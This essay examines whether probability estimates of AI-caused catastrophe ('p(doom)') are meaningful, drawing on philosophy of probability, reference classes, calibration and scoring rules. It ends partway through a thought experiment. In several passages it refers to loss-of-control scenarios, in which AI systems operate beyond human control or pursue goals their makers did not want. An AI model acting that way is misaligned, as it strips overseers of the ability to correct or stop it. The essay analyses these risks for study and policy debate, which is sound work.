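# Whether probability estimates of AI catastrophe mean anything without a measure of controllability

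## The estimates and the objection to them

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term started as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s and spread in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI. It reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. A senior colleague backed him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Several commentators replied that nobody has any basis for such numbers. One version of this objection is that the numbers must be arbitrary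 because nobody has a validated technical measure of whether people can control advanced AI.

A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event considers it as likely as randomly drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Most of the famous figures come from interviews and social media posts. Forecasting researchers get theirs by elicitation, a procedure for getting probabilities from experts, usually with fixed wording, a deadline and time to think.

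### The spread of the numbers

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near 0% to near 100%. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, at 99%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists him at 99.99%. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 in 100 at the first figure and 1 in 10,000 at the second. Field records the estimate of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and founder of AMI Labs, as effectively zero. In Axios, LeCun calls any guess a wild one and rates doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

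People inside the laboratories tend to give figures in between. Evan Hubinger, the colleague who answered Coxon, leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and reports that he personally puts the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

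Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has given several estimates. In 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, within thirty years according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. That same year he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies; the lower range allows for the views of people who disagree with him. On CNN in December 2025 he repeated "10 to 20%", but Storyboard18 reported this as the chance of AI taking over the world, which people might survive. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% for extinction seemed "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible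 estimate, and Harford (2026) starts from that admission in *The problem with P(doom)*.

### Different questions under one name

Hinton's range has been applied to two different events, and estimates from different speakers also refer to different events. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human being, while Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes in which most people live. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly 10% of the world's population and leaves room for recovery, and an existential risk as one that ends humanity or permanently forecloses its future. Speakers often blur the two. The paper classes a stable, unremovable totalitarian regime as an existential risk, so by its definition a world with billions of people alive can count as doom.

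Estimates of AI catastrophe depend on which event is being estimated. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in one elicitation exercise, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions) and other experts put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.38%. The first estimate is more than five times the second, though a headline would use the same name for both events.

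Loss of control is another event, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes it from mass death. In a post quoted by Axios, he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment, and adds that most people *could* then die. Someone who agreed with him might report a high probability of disempowerment and a middling one of extinction, and both would be called p(doom).

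Differing deadlines make the estimates just as hard to compare. If the risk held steady at 10% per decade, it would come to 27% over thirty years and about 54% by 2100. Nobody claims that the risk is steady, but on that assumption Hubinger's "above 10%" over ten years is more alarming than Hinton's "10 to 20%" over thirty, which works out at roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade. A group of AI forecasting programs described by Harford put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These are only upper bounds, but an estimate clearly needs to be given with its deadline. The deadline often gets lost in reporting. The Irish Times gave 2030 as the date for Hubinger's figure, which shortens his ten years to about four.

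Then there are conditions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, observe that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, and they distinguish it from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives. By transformative AI they mean machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If we ignore AI catastrophes that happen without such machines, the two quantities stand in a simple relation:

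P(doom) = P(TAI) × P(doom | TAI)

Two people might both give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline, and a 50% chance of ending in extinction if it does. Asked about the risk, one might answer "50%", meaning the chance of extinction if the AI arrives by then, and the other "10%", meaning the chance that it arrives by then and ends in extinction. Christiano's statement is also conditional. It concerns superintelligence built without better alignment, and he may hope that someone will develop better alignment.

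So loosely worded questions explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and found that their opinions fell into two clusters, which he labels "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected future systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could just switch off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Average agreement with the statement about switching off was 2.93 out of 5 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers. The sample is weak (one in ten of those invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers), and a correlation between beliefs does not show which belief produces which. But the survey suggests that the disagreement is about control and that much of it would remain even if the questions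 were perfectly worded.

### The objection as an argument

Controllability is the degree to which people can make an AI system do what they intend, and correct or stop it, even when it is more capable than they are. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts public estimates by something close to controllability, from those of people who think external control suffices to those of people who think the alignment problem has no solution. If controllability explains the difference between a 1% estimate and a 99% estimate, it is natural to ask whether anyone has measured it. A validated measure would track controllability and predict the outcomes that matter, as a thermometer tracks temperature and a high reading predicts a burnt hand.

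1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends mainly on whether people can control advanced AI.
2. Nobody has a validated technical measure of controllability.
3. If nobody has measured the main thing a probability depends on, that probability is arbitrary.
4. So the published estimates are arbitrary.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts the first three steps must accept the fourth. No critic quoted here combines all four, though, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any of them.

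The fullest related argument is in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They hold that a forecaster can justify a risk estimate with similar past cases or a trustworthy theory, and that AI catastrophe has neither, so any estimate of it is a guess. They also come close to premise 1. They write that none of the usual historical comparisons bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they call these "the central sources of uncertainty", so control is only one of two sources. In their preface to the 2026 repost, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask policymakers to recognise that the figures do not come from "a validated model or method".

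That phrase and premise 2 concern different things, though they sound alike. A validated *method of forecasting* is a way of producing probabilities that has proved reliable, while a validated *measure of controllability* is an instrument applied to an AI system. Someone could have the instrument and still not know the odds of catastrophe, because they would not know who will build what, or how carefully. A forecaster could also have a proven method without the instrument, as insurers priced fire risk long before anyone could measure how a building burns. The objection works only if lacking the instrument is enough by itself to make the estimates meaningless.

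Others have stated the conclusion with less supporting argument. Axios says flatly that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that people assign probabilities to things when they have no "ability or framework" to do so. Neither mentions measuring control.

The testimony closest to premise 2 comes from people who are worried. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger said in the same exchange that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both men are describing the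 lack of a means of control, not the lack of a way to measure controllability. Hubinger gives his figure alongside the lack of a plan, which he clearly treats as a reason to worry. The objection is that a related gap, the lack of a measure of controllability, makes his figure worthless. The disagreement is over whether ignorance about control should raise a probability estimate, widen its range or make it meaningless.

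Premise 1 is also more plausible for some routes to existential catastrophe than for others. It is most plausible for the scenario that most of the worried researchers have in mind, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues something they did not want. But experts generally worry about two broad routes, as Axios reports, and in one of them people use powerful AI as a weapon. An AI system that does exactly what its operator intends is fully controllable by that operator, and it could still help them build a pathogen. Grey and Segerie add harms that no one intends and no single system causes, such as ordinary people gradually losing power as institutions hand their decisions to machines. Even a perfect measure of controllability would tell us little about risks like these.

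### Three things "meaningful" can mean

The remaining issues are premise 3 and the word "arbitrary". People who call the estimates meaningless are making at least three separate complaints, and the debate tends to shift between them.

One objection is that the number makes no definite claim. This is sometimes plainly true, since "My p(doom) is 20%" is hardly a claim until the speaker specifies an event and a deadline. Cosmos Institute's objection goes deeper. It holds that every p(doom) reports the speaker's state of mind, that such reports only have to be consistent with one another, and that a claim that cannot be wrong about the world tells us nothing about it. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, starts from much the same reading but reaches a much milder conclusion, that anyone may put a number on the risk so long as everybody understands that it expresses subjective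 confidence and is nothing like lottery odds. Many listeners do not understand this. Inside a laboratory, Axios remarks, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but an airline passenger who heard the same figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane.

A different complaint is that the evidence does not constrain the number. A guess about what is inside a locked safe with an unknown history has content, since someone could open the safe and look, but there is no evidence to favor it over a different guess. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a similar complaint about AI forecasts, saying they are all over the place "because we are clueless". Yet in the same passage, which The Irish Times quotes, she judges that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the gloomier group she compares them with. She could not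 say that if we were entirely clueless. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, as Axios reports, but he also called 10% "not unreasonable", which implies that some other figures would be unreasonable. Both of them seem to believe that the evidence constrains the number, but only weakly.

The remaining objection is that the estimates are not good enough to act on. *AI as Normal Technology* applies this objection to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they allow that companies may find it helpful. But a government that restricts what people may do owes the public an explanation, and they argue that a stranger's hunch is not an adequate one. A probability estimate might therefore be reasonable for the person who holds it without being a sufficient basis for a law.

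"Arbitrary" is a complaint about evidence. If premises 1 to 3 are true, they show that nothing determines the number, but they do not show that it lacks content, as the example of the safe makes clear. They bear on action only with a further premise about how well supported a number must be before anyone may use it, and that standard varies with the decision. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify large spending on safety research. If they are right, someone deciding on that spending has little need to know whether the figure is 3% or 30%. Harford describes a case in which even an accurate figure would not have been enough. A big maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power, and may have got the quantity exactly right. But it had not asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and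 games consoles, which was the only thing it needed to know as a company that sold mainframes.

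## What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

The complaint that a p(doom) makes no definite claim is an old complaint about probabilities of one-time events, now applied to AI. If an urn holds three white balls and seven black ones, anyone who doubts that the chance of drawing white is 30% can check by drawing and replacing balls many times. Nobody can check "there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100" this way, because the century will happen only once and a catastrophe will either occur or not. Philosophers disagree about what the 10% could refer to in such a case.

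### What the rival interpretations make of the 10%

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts theories of probability by three ideas: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and how a physical system tends to behave regardless of what anyone thinks.

Frequentists define a probability as a proportion, the number of times something happens divided by the number of trials. By 2100 there will have been one trial, so the proportion will be 0 or 1, never 10%. The same problem arises for a fair coin tossed only once, and philosophers call it the problem of the single case. Some frequentists therefore appeal to the proportion that would emerge if the trial were repeated forever. A 10% probability of AI catastrophe would then mean that in an endless run of twenty-first centuries, one in ten would contain a catastrophe. But someone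 has to decide what stays the same from one century to the next, such as the laboratories or the politicians, and there may be no fact about how the imaginary centuries would go. Richard von Mises, who worked out this view in detail, accepted that a single person's probability of death "has no meaning at all for us". His theory requires infinite sequences, so by his standard a probability of death has no meaning for a million people either, and anyone who rejects p(doom) on these grounds also has to reject the probabilities used in life insurance.

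On the propensity view, a probability is a physical tendency. The philosopher Karl Popper developed this view to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics such as "this radium atom has a 1/2 chance of decaying in 1600 years". A 10% chance of AI catastrophe would be a feature of the world as it now stands, and everyone could be mistaken about it. Many listeners probably understand a p(doom) this way. Physicists can estimate a radium atom's chance of decaying by watching other radium atoms, but nobody can set up the present state of the world a second time to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Critics also object that calling something a propensity explains very little about what it is.

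Logical theories, which John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap developed, treat a probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim. "10%" would mean that everything we know supports the prediction of catastrophe to degree 0.1, and a person could get this number wrong as they could get a sum wrong. Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for turning evidence into such numbers. The simplest candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we describe the alternatives. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if we spread it over face areas, and 1/8 if we spread it over volumes. Similarly, if we divide the future of AI into "catastrophe"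 and "no catastrophe", the principle gives catastrophe 50%. If we divide it into "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "neither", the two catastrophes together get 67%.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a looser version, in which we can sensibly ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence without an operational definition of that probability. In a criminal investigation, for example, there may be a fact about how strongly the evidence points to each suspect, even though no detective has a formula for it. A researcher who wants their p(doom) to be more than a report of their own opinion probably wants something like this probability on the evidence.

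Subjectivists take the 10% to be the speaker's degree of belief. This makes the sentence meaningful, provided they can explain what it means to believe something to degree 0.1.

### Credences as betting rates

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, said that he could not perceive the logical relations that Keynes described. In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) argued instead that the odds a person will accept on bets can measure the strength of their beliefs. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned this into a definition. Your credence in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone with a 10% credence in catastrophe would buy or sell, for £0.10, a ticket that pays £1 if catastrophe comes.

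The definition leads to an argument that credences must obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 30% to catastrophe by 2100 and 80% to no catastrophe. They must then regard 30p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if catastrophe happens by 2100, and 80p as fair for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets at those prices, they spend £1.10 and get back £1 whatever happens, so they are certain to lose 10p.

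| | If catastrophe happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two tickets | −£1.10 | −£1.10 |
| Catastrophe ticket pays | £1.00 | £0 |
| No-catastrophe ticket pays | £0 | £1.00 |
| Net result | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

They lose 10p whatever happens. If they had given 30% and 60% instead, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from them for 90p and collected £1. They can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two percentages add up to exactly 100%. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone whose credences break the laws of probability is open to one. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey those laws. Philosophers call such credences coherent.

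The bookmaker only exposes a fault in the person's beliefs, which is that they have valued the same prospect in two ways. Their choice would therefore depend, as Ramsey put it, on "the precise form in which the options were offered". In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his psychological account of subjective probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability.

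Money is a poor unit for this, since a pound means more to a pauper than to a billionaire, and some people simply enjoy gambling. Ramsey, and later the American statistician Leonard Savage, therefore derived credences from preferences in general. Suppose a person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it doesn't. Writing u for how much they value each outcome, their credence in X is

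P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

If they value C at 0, A at 10 and B at 100, their credence in X is 10%. Savage proved in 1954 that a person's preferences, if they satisfy certain consistency axioms, determine a single probability function and a scale of values.

### A bet nobody could collect

Extinction is a problem for the betting definition because nobody would be left to pay or collect the winnings. A person who was sure of doom would refuse to pay even a penny for a ticket on it, and so would a person who was sure of survival, so the price each would pay doesn't distinguish their opposite beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that a man in Britain bet on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. His bet is weak evidence of what he believed.

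The usual reply defines a person's credence as the betting price they regard as fair to both sides, whether or not they would take the bet. Someone can judge that odds of nine to one against extinction favour neither side without expecting to collect, just as they can compare the likelihood of extinction with that of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic hands over £100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity still exists at the deadline. Ignoring interest, a pessimist with a 10% credence in extinction breaks even by promising £111, rising to £200 at 50% and £10,000 at 99%. Bets like this are possible, but the terms also depend on how much the pessimist wants cash now and whether the sceptic trusts them to repay it. If the deadline were 2100, most people making such bets today would die before it.

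Ramsey also remarked that every decision is in a sense a bet. Someone who stops paying into a pension because they expect an AI catastrophe is betting on that belief. David Lewis, an American philosopher, proposed that a person's credences are those that, together with their desires, best make sense of how they are disposed to act. Lewis's account can in principle apply to beliefs about extinction, but one pension decision is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and desires.

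In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that incoherent credences are a mistake even if nobody survives to settle a bet. It treats each credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. One way to measure the total error is to add up the squared errors. For the person who gives 30% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe, the total is 1.13 if catastrophe happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. With 25% and 75%, the totals would be 1.125 and 0.125, which are smaller in both cases. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens, for any measure of distance with certain plausible properties.

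### What coherence leaves open

A person who assigns 1% to catastrophe and 99% to no catastrophe is coherent, and so is a person who reverses those numbers. No bookmaker can use either person's probabilities to construct a set of bets that guarantees them a loss, and no alternative estimate would be more accurate than either of theirs in every outcome.

Coherence rules out some combinations of probabilities. Anyone who gives extinction 10% must give existential catastrophe at least 10%, because extinction is one form of it. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 cannot also give a 30% chance that it will arrive by then and kill everyone. A p(doom) therefore has content in that it commits the speaker to other beliefs and, given their values, to some choices over others. But many absurd beliefs are also coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points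 out that, under the most permissive subjectivism, you could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, so long as your other credences fit. Ordinary beliefs can be consistent and still false, and coherent credences need some comparable way of being wrong.

Many subjectivists accept further constraints for this reason, such as requiring credences to match known frequencies or physical chances. On Lewis's version, if all you know about a coin toss is that the chance of heads is 1/2, your credence in heads should be 1/2. People also defer to experts, such as weather forecasters. These constraints help little with AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the physical chance, if there is one, and the experts disagree. Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely determines what a rational person's credence should be, and the strictest of them allow exactly one answer. If they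 are right, at least one of our two coherent people is unreasonable, but we would have to examine the evidence to find out which.

### Choosing what to count

Past frequencies are the most familiar evidence for a probability. To use them, we need a reference class, the set of past cases from which we estimate the frequency. Any event belongs to many such classes. Alan Hájek, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's article, gives the example of his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups.

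People have suggested comparing AI to past technologies, industrial accidents, and species displaced by more capable ones. To see how much the choice of comparison matters, we can apply a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for learning from a run of cases. If something has happened N times out of N, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at (N + 1)/(N + 2). So if N cases have passed without an extinction, the chance that the next case brings one is 1/(N + 2). The counts below are round numbers for illustration.

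| What AI is a case of | Past cases | Chance of extinction in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable species meeting a close relative | 5 other human species, all now extinct | 86% |
| A major technology | 100, none of which ended humanity | 1% |
| An invention of any kind | 10,000, none of which ended humanity | 0.01% |
| A serious industrial accident | 1,000, none of which ended humanity | 0.1% per accident |

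Every row is open to dispute. The Neanderthals may have died out for reasons other than competition with our ancestors, and plenty of species less capable than humans are doing well. Moving from "major technologies" to "inventions" cuts the estimate by a factor of about a hundred, though nothing about AI has changed. The last row gives the chance per accident, so we also need to know how many accidents to expect. If there were a hundred serious AI accidents this century, the same rule would give about a 9% chance that at least one of them ends humanity. Any count of humanity's past technologies was bound to show no extinctions, because people can only make the count if humanity has survived.

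Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, not just frequentism. Cosmos Institute applies his argument to AI and concludes that there is no principled way to choose between classes such as "new technology going wrong" and "species-level catastrophe". A subjectivist who weighs everything she knows instead of choosing a class still has to decide which facts are relevant and how much they matter. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, makes this point about his own lifespan. He says that all the relevant evidence fixes the right class, but that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that a doctor who reinterprets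 a patient's probability as a credence has not solved the real problem, which is deciding what to take into account.

Many forecasts are useful despite the reference class problem, though. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that the problem differs between cases only in degree. They suggest that estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the choice of past data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. They also quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who notes that one could class a Greek exit from the eurozone as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone is making many individual predictions at once, but cannot solve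 it for one individual case. An insurer has thousands of drivers, but the AI forecaster has only one case, and the classes in the table give estimates that differ by a factor of several thousand.

### Alexander's defence and the Popperian reply

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for unique events. It starts from the widely accepted idea that an expert can usefully tell us that people probably won't land on Mars before 2050. But unlikelihood comes in degrees. Reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both very unlikely, but not equally so. We could invent more phrases to mark such differences, or we could use percentages, which give us a hundred levels that everyone already understands. A space agency might well act differently if the chance of a Mars landing is 5% than if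 it is 25%.

Critics reply that a percentage suggests more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander answers with three cases: a fair coin, a coin that you suspect is biased but don't know which way, and some unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into two bins and labelled "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. Your probability of heads should be 50% in each case, although you know far more about the fair coin. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and is not supposed to describe how much you know. Anyone who wants to know that can ask. (Some philosophers would instead use a range of probabilities for the unknown process.)

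Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figure would do better over the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If someone still insists that 17% is not really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

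He argues that a person who knew nothing about AI should put the probability of catastrophe at 50%. Most people find this absurd, which he takes to show that they do know something. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. A number is the clearest way to report the estimate they reach after weighing such things.

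Alexander's point about language is a good one, and it is enough to answer the charge that "a 10% chance" is meaningless when the event is unique.­­­­­­

The Samotsvety example gives Alexander less support. Their 17% is trustworthy because of their other forecasts, and Alexander grants that people hold AI probabilities less firmly. The 50% starting point is also weak, because it depends on dividing the future into exactly two outcomes. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts criticize it while responding to all five of his arguments, without defending frequentism. But Alexander doesn't need that starting point, because nobody is totally ignorant about AI.

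The more serious objection in principle comes from Popper's philosophy of science, which requires a claim to risk refutation. An essay from Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, since the estimate allows for both a good outcome and a bad one. The essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that he was wrong. The essay also rejects the "shmrobability" move, arguing that people should stop using the number in expected value calculations if it is a rough heuristic, and that it should meet the standards for a serious policy input if it is used as one.

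Some Popperians would do without credences. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing ideas, criticising them for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, and acting on the one that survives. If several survive, it recommends continuing until only one does. This is good advice when there is time, but a government may have to decide how much to spend on AI safety while several views still survive.

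The refutation argument also applies to much more than AI, because no single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A 30% chance of rain on Tuesday is compatible with both rain and no rain that day. A Popperian can reject that forecast too, or accept it because we can check the forecaster's many other forecasts. Cosmos Institute accepts it for that reason, and accepts a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire on the same grounds. But the ceasefire is also a unique event, so uniqueness alone cannot be the trouble with p(doom). The trouble must be that we have no good test of forecasts of this kind, which is a claim about the available evidence.

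In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They object on empirical grounds that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable and too poorly justified to guide policy. In their view, calling an estimate subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining its basis. They accept that people can estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe, even one larger than any impact on record, because scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to extrapolate to large ones. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that this could change, but they don't expect it to soon.

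## Calibration and whether catastrophe forecasts can be scored

A forecaster who has neither similar past cases nor a trustworthy theory can still appeal to a track record. Most people who rely on weather forecasts know nothing about atmospheric physics, but they trust the forecasts because earlier ones were accurate. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that track records have been invaluable for forecasting geopolitical events, but argue that track records can't show whose estimate of AI catastrophe to trust, because such a catastrophe is too rare, too far off and too unlike anything forecasters have predicted before.

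### Calibration, resolution and scores

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives 10% will happen, and about three in ten of the events she gives 30%.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. His colleague says "10%" on 60 of the days, and it rains on 6 of them. She says "60%" on the other 40, and it rains on 24. She is perfectly calibrated too, but her forecasts also separate the drier days from the wetter ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution.

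The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and his colleague 0.15. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how to split the score into three parts (some authors reverse its sign or double it, which changes nothing important):

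Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared distance between the overall frequency of rain and its frequency on each kind of day. For the colleague, this is 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.06. Her miscalibration is zero. If she had said "90%" on the 40 wetter days, her miscalibration would have been 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.036 and her score 0.186. She would still have beaten the man who says "30%" every day, so a badly calibrated forecaster can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one.

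The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

| Forecast | Brier penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Log penalty if the event happens | Log penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
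| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.30 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. Someone with a credence of 10% who reports 10% expects a log penalty of 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.33. If she reports 1%, she expects 0.47, and if she reports 20%, she expects 0.36.

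The Brier and log scores treat small probabilities differently. When an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance gets almost the same Brier penalty as one who gave it a 1 in 100 chance. Under the log score, the first forecaster's penalty is twice as large as the second's, and the penalty is infinite for anyone who said the event was impossible. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for existential risks for this reason.

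### One forecast, and nobody left to score it

We can score a single forecast, but we can't check its calibration, because no single outcome can refute an estimate of 10%. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and the set has to be large. If 100 events each have a 10% chance of happening, usually about 4 to 16 of them will. If each has a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, which is also what we would expect if the true chance were one in a million.

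A good record on everyday questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of catastrophe are reliable either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that are calibrated by the usual standard but unreliable for extreme events.

Forecasts of extinction are hard to score, just as they are hard to bet on, because nobody would be left to read the scores if it happened. If it doesn't happen, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score and every other forecast does worse. A forecaster who cares only about scores that somebody will see should therefore report 0%, whatever she believes. The usual guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score fails here because it depends on scoring both outcomes.

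Survivors could still learn a little from the scores. If someone gives extinction a 99% chance by a certain date and the date passes without it, their log penalty is 4.61. But the penalties for 1% and 10% would differ by less than 0.1, so survival is strong evidence against near-certain forecasts of extinction but does little to distinguish between low ones. People could also score forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since most people would survive it.

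Forecasts of AI catastrophe may take a long time to score. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could fully settle until 2022. The researchers deliberately chose slow changes with known antecedents, whereas forecasters don't agree on what the antecedents of an AI catastrophe would be.

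### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine that forecaster A gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and forecaster B gives it one in a million. They say we shouldn't trust A's estimate more, even if A has the better track record. A might be slightly better on everyday questions while hugely overestimating the chance of rare events, and they claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises that mistake.

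They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is better by construction, but how many forecasts would we need from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better?

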